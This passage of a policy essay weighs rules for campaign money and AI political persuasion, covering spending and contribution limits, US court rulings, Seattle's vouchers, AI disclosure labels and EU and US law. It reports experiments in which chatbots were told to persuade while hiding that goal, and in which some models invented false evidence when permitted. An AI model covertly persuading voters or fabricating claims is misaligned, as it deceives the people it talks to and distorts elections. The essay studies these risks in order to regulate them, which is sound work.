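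A spending limit would still be useful if AI made persuasion cheaper. At the first section's invented prices, AI would let a campaign with a $100,000 limit persuade about 198 voters instead of 67. A rival at the same limit would gain just as much, so the two would stay level however cheap AI became. But wealthy donors could still gain an advantage by spending money that the limit doesn't cover. Brazil's results may not apply to a country where donors can pay an outside group, because Brazil has no equivalent of a super PAC and gives candidates free television and radio time.

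### Limits on contributions

Contribution limits affect a different part of the identity, the political value of each dollar to its donor. Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz (2021), in *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?*, describe a donor who gave $3,000 to the winning candidate for mayor of Amalfi, Colombia. The donor later signed 86 contracts with the town, worth more than half a million dollars, and only five went through competitive tender.

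Colombia limits how much a campaign may raise based on the number of registered voters. At one threshold, the limit rises from about $17,000 to $32,000, so Gulzar and colleagues compared towns just above and just below it. In towns with the higher limit, the top donor's share of campaign funds was 9.1 percentage points higher. Each donor to the winner received three more contracts, and cost overruns on donors' contracts were 214% larger.

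Those are large effects, but they come from small towns where a mayor can hand out contracts with little competition. Fowler and colleagues found that American companies gained no detectable benefit from backing a winning candidate. Contribution limits probably reduce the return to wealth most where officials have a lot of discretion over who gets public money.

### What the US Constitution allows

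In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions, because a large gift could be a bribe, but struck down limits on spending, which it treated as a form of speech. Congress therefore can't limit candidates' spending as Brazil and Britain do. *Citizens United* extended the protection to independent spending by companies and unions. Harvey (2019) concludes that the reasoning behind the distinction between contributions and spending has little empirical foundation, but the distinction is still law.

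Later rulings left even less room for regulation. In 2011 the Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave extra public money to candidates whose opponents outspent them, and in 2014 it removed the limit on one person's total contributions, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026).

In the latest case, *NRSC v. FEC*, the Court struck down limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The decision, issued on 30 June 2026 by six votes to three, overturned the Court's 2001 ruling, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026). In 2024 the limits ranged from $123,600 to $3.7 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state, and from $61,800 to $123,600 for a House candidate, CBS News reported.

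The Court's reasoning may have more lasting effects than the result. According to the summary in the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the government may now restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption (contributions in exchange for official acts) or its appearance. The Court expressly rejected "undue influence" as a reason. A law that restricts campaign money to give rich and poor more equal influence would therefore be unconstitutional even if it worked.

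The ruling left in place the limits on gifts from individuals and PACs and the ban on super PACs coordinating with candidates, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out. The ruling could either reduce or increase the influence of the richest donors. Each donor can give a party only a limited amount, so if parties take over some of the work of super PACs, the largest donors may matter slightly less. But someone who has already given a candidate the legal maximum can now do more for that candidate by giving to the party.

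Maine is testing whether a state can limit gifts to super PACs. In November 2024 nearly 75% of its voters approved a cap, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. Under the law, nobody may give a committee more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state or local candidates, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. The court blocked the law in July 2025, relying on *Citizens United*. A federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*).

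The law's defenders say it fits the Court's test. Equal Citizens (2025), a campaign group, notes in a brief that the Court has consistently upheld contribution limits as a way to prevent bribery, and that a donor can bribe a politician through a super PAC as well as directly. Opponents argue that if independent spending can't corrupt anyone, neither can contributions that fund it.

A national cap like Maine's would drastically restrict giving to super PACs. One person could give each super PAC $10,000 over two years, whereas Elon Musk gave about $445 million in the 2026 cycle. The Constitution would still let him buy advertisements directly, so the cap wouldn't stop rich people from spending, but it would make it harder for them to pool their money and would make them put their own names on the ads.

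### Public money for small donors

If governments can't reduce what the rich spend, they can fund donations from other residents. New York City matches small local donations at up to eight dollars for each dollar given. Seattle gives residents four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates for city office. Candidates who accept vouchers agree to lower contribution limits and a spending cap. *Buckley* allows these conditions because candidates choose whether to take part.

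Griffith and Noonen (2021), in *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, compared Seattle with other cities in Washington state and California. Seattle's campaign vouchers increased total contributions in city council races by 62% to 100%, the number of donors by 400%, and the number of candidates by 76% to 86%. The increase in candidates is evidence against the concern that public funding protects incumbents. Private donations may have fallen, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

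Seattle voters renewed the city's democracy voucher programme in August 2025 for ten years at $4.5 million a year, according to Sundberg (2025), in *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing*. The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report* shows that every winning candidate that year took part. Candidates received $3.7 million from 45,773 residents, about 9% of the number of voucher packets the city sent out. Running the programme cost another $1.9 million, or 52 cents for every dollar that reached a candidate.

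However, vouchers don't make donors representative of Seattle's residents. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed 146,626 people through nine elections and found that the new donors came mostly from groups that already gave more, such as white, older and richer residents. The Commission's report says instead that voucher users represent every corner of the city. Yorgason's evidence is stronger, although it covers only people who stayed registered in Seattle for 16 years, who are probably more settled than the average tenant.

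Vouchers can move power from the very rich to the fairly well-off, even if they do little for the poor. Yorgason found 117 new donors in the second-highest tenth of incomes for every 100 in the second-lowest. That gap is small compared with the one in ordinary political giving. In outside spending on the 2026 midterms, 1% of donors gave 98% of the money.

Vouchers also can't stop super PACs from spending. Seattle candidates in expensive races can ask to be released from the spending cap and raise cash again, but they then can't accept more vouchers. A national programme would need to be large to compete. If 9% of America's roughly 260 million adults used vouchers, and each gave as much as the average Seattle user ($81), candidates would receive about $1.9 billion. That is more than half of what House and Senate candidates raised for 2026, and about half of what outside groups spent.

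AI might make vouchers work better. Chatbots were good at getting people who already supported a cause to sign petitions, and asking supporters for a free voucher is a similar request. In Seattle, 42% of returned vouchers came on forms that campaigns had collected, so asking people evidently helps. No one seems to have tested using a chatbot to ask for vouchers.

### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment from the week before, in which 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and not to reveal this goal.

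The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and three in ten of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

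We can't tell which part of the longer disclosure worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose might put people off more than learning the purpose itself, so a campaign that was open from the start might lose less of its persuasive effect. But participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, while real voters could leave as soon as they read the disclosure, which would reduce exposure as well as the persuasive effect.

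A general warning may do nearly as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the chatbots' effect by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). They did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

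In the second experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the warning also said which side the AI would argue for. People may mainly need a reminder that a chatbot can be set up to persuade them, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the extra detail. Neither study shows whether warnings still work after people have seen them many times.

If disclosure halves the effect of a conversation, it doubles the cost per persuaded voter. The estimates of $48 to $74 from the 2024 tuition experiment would rise to $96 to $148, which would remove most or all of the chatbot's apparent advantage over the $100 estimate for advertising.

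But the rule would take a larger share of influence from a small group than from a large one. In the earlier example of a House district, chatbot ads on Meta persuaded about 65 people for a tenants' group with $5,000 and 130 for a super PAC with $10 million. Halving the effect would halve everything the tenants' group achieved. The super PAC would persuade 65 fewer people but still have almost its entire budget for television, which the rule doesn't cover. The disclosure also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, which would hurt a union more than a super PAC.

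Disclosure may still be worthwhile, since voters have an interest in knowing when someone is trying to persuade them. An education campaign about AI would avoid most compliance costs because schools or election offices could run it, but it would still weaken honest persuaders along with dishonest ones.

### Accuracy, speed and length

A rule that chatbots must tell the truth looks technically possible. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, its promotion of conspiracy theories weakened, and the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for them fell from 23% to 6%.

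The researchers also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. About 4% of GPT-5.2's claims for the theories were then false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. One company had evidently built a model that made mostly true claims even with this permission.

A rule against lying in campaigns may become more useful as AI replaces human persuaders. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people were least persuasive when they argued for claims they knew to be false. AI models were also more persuasive with true claims than with false ones, but the difference was smaller. A campaign that replaces its staff with chatbots may therefore lose less persuasive power when it lies.

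Accuracy rules barely restrain campaigns that mislead with carefully chosen facts, and they require someone to decide what is true. If a government agency decides, incumbents could use it against their critics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false, so an American accuracy law would probably fail. Companies can set the same rule for their own models without that constitutional problem.

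Limits on how fast and how much a chatbot can write could remove AI's lead over coached debaters, which disappeared when the chatbot had to type like a human. The limits would reduce the effect per person, but persuasion would remain cheaper than before because a chatbot would still cost far less than a debater. The limits would not affect AI phone calls, which already run at the speed of speech.

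Limits on length would also have to be severe, because in *Just the Facts*, replies about half as long were just as persuasive. A legal maximum low enough to reduce persuasion would stop a voter from getting a full answer to a serious question, and American courts would probably treat it as a limit on speech. No country is known to have adopted such a maximum.

### Europe's advertising and manipulation rules

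The EU's Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label, name their sponsor and explain how personal data was used to choose their audience. It doesn't cover chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recommends it as a better model for them than the AI Act's requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI.

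Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 instead of complying with the rules. This removed one of the cheapest ways to find people willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot. The American estimates relied on Meta ads, which cost about $3 to $4 per conversation. In the influence-per-dollar identity, losing those ads reduces the number of people exposed per dollar.

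Closing an advertising channel probably doesn't help poorer campaigns. A large party can move its budget to television, posters or the post where the law allows. A new party or a local charity has fewer alternatives, and incumbents get news coverage without paying for it. Strict national spending limits would reduce this disadvantage in some countries. The case shows that a rule written to inform voters can close a channel completely if the companies that own it decide compliance isn't worth the trouble.

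Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover a chatbot that openly gives accurate arguments, but it might cover one that secretly argued with its users about politics. Regulators would still have to show significant harm, which could be hard because eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only 1 percentage point in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

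A lesser-known part of the Act may affect campaigns more. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. A large supplier can spread the fixed cost of these duties over many customers, but a volunteer with an open model can't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027.

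### American rules on AI in campaigns

The United States has no general federal law on AI in campaigns. More than half the states have passed laws on political deepfakes, usually requiring a label or banning them close to an election. These laws face constitutional challenges, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two in California. The state laws also target fake videos, and there is little sign that fake videos won many votes in the 2026 midterms.

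Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot in online conversations to influence someone's vote while misleading them into thinking it is human. The British experiment suggests that such a law would hardly reduce persuasion, because people nearly always know they are talking to a bot.

Rules on telephone calls could matter more, since calling is one of the few ways AI might cut the cost of exposure for large campaigns. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls apply to AI, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before an AI voice calls their mobile phone. Consent is easier to get from supporters than from undecided voters, so the rule favours groups that already have many members. The ruling is vulnerable because courts no longer have to follow the agency's reading of the law.

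### Lobbying and public comments

A disclosure law could require the sponsors of public comment campaigns to identify themselves. Nobody has established, for example, who paid for the 20,000 comments against southern California's clean-heating rules. Federal lobbying law covers direct contact with lawmakers and officials but not campaigns that get the public to write to them, and the Senate voted against including such campaigns in 2007. Washington state already requires the sponsors of large campaigns of this kind to report their spending.

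Extending these laws to AI would mean reporting how many messages software had written, as well as who paid. The Supreme Court has been fairly friendly to disclosure rules. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld lobbying disclosure and mentioned "artificially stimulated" letter campaigns. No good evidence shows how much disclosure would change officials' decisions, but it could at least let them discount letters from a gas company's campaign without also discounting letters from tenants.

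A spending threshold would largely meet the usual objection to filing requirements, which is that paperwork discourages small groups from organising. If the law covered only campaigns costing more than $50,000, for example, a tenants' association that used a chatbot to help its members write would have nothing to file.

Identity checks would stop forged comments more directly, but US agencies don't generally require them. Sending each commenter a confirmation link by email is cheap and burdens everyone equally, but an AI agent with its own email accounts could click the link. Checking names against official records would be harder to evade. It would also exclude some people who have recently moved or lack documents, and a tenant might not want to criticise a landlord under a verified name.

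Agencies could instead check a random sample and tell board members the result. The southern California agency tried something like this, but only five of the 172 people it contacted replied. Requiring senders to give a working phone number would make a sample more useful without making everyone prove who they are.

### Equal terms from AI suppliers

American broadcasters that sell airtime to one candidate must offer rivals the same opportunity, and must charge candidates their lowest rate in the weeks before an election. No similar law applies to AI companies. Such a law would matter if these companies started selling campaigns access to their chatbots' users.

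Equal prices would prevent a supplier from favouring its friends, but the richer campaign could still buy more conversations. Limiting how many each campaign could buy would narrow the gap, but would be hard to defend because the Supreme Court has rejected laws meant to equalise influence. Equal terms for customers also wouldn't change what the assistant says by default. A law regulating those defaults would be even harder to defend, because in 1974 the Court refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

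Companies can restrict political uses without these legal problems, and some already do. Their policies are voluntary, though, and can change within weeks. Customers who can afford to adapt an open model can also evade a ban most easily, so a ban may hurt a council candidate more than a super PAC. Publishing an assistant's instructions would be an easier and more useful commitment, since Grok's published prompts helped outsiders trace what xAI had done to it.

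### Comparing the rules

The table gives rough judgements. The incumbency column refers to whether a rule would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

| Rule | Evidence of an effect | Legal position in the United States | Risk of protecting incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Strong, from Brazil and Britain | Unconstitutional if compulsory | Low |
| Caps on gifts to super PACs | Indirect, from Colombia | Blocked in Maine, under appeal | Unclear |
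| Vouchers | Good on donors and candidates, none on policy | Lawful if candidates can opt out | Low |
| "This is AI" labels | Good evidence that they don't reduce persuasion | Probably lawful | Low |
| Disclosure of persuasive intent | Halves the effect in a survey experiment | Plausible but untested | Moderate |
| Accuracy rules | Good for false claims, weak for selective ones | Very difficult for governments | High if officials judge the truth |
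| Limits on speed and length | One experiment | Probably unconstitutional | Moderate |
| Closing online advertising to politics | No direct evidence | Platforms may choose to do it | High |
| Disclosure of paid letter campaigns | Little | Lawful, and in force in some states | Low with a threshold |

The evidence is strongest for compulsory spending limits, which would also keep working as AI got cheaper. Countries that already have them should probably make sure they cover outside groups too. The United States can't adopt them without a constitutional amendment or a different Supreme Court. Vouchers are its most promising alternative because they help people who have no money to give, and their benefit doesn't depend on how persuasive AI turns out to be.

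Requiring disclosure of intent would cost much less than vouchers and has better evidence behind it than any other rule aimed at AI. To avoid widening the gap between rich and poor, a law could apply only to campaigns above a certain budget, as many disclosure laws already do. The smallest campaigns' chatbots would then give voters no warning, but those campaigns reach the fewest people.
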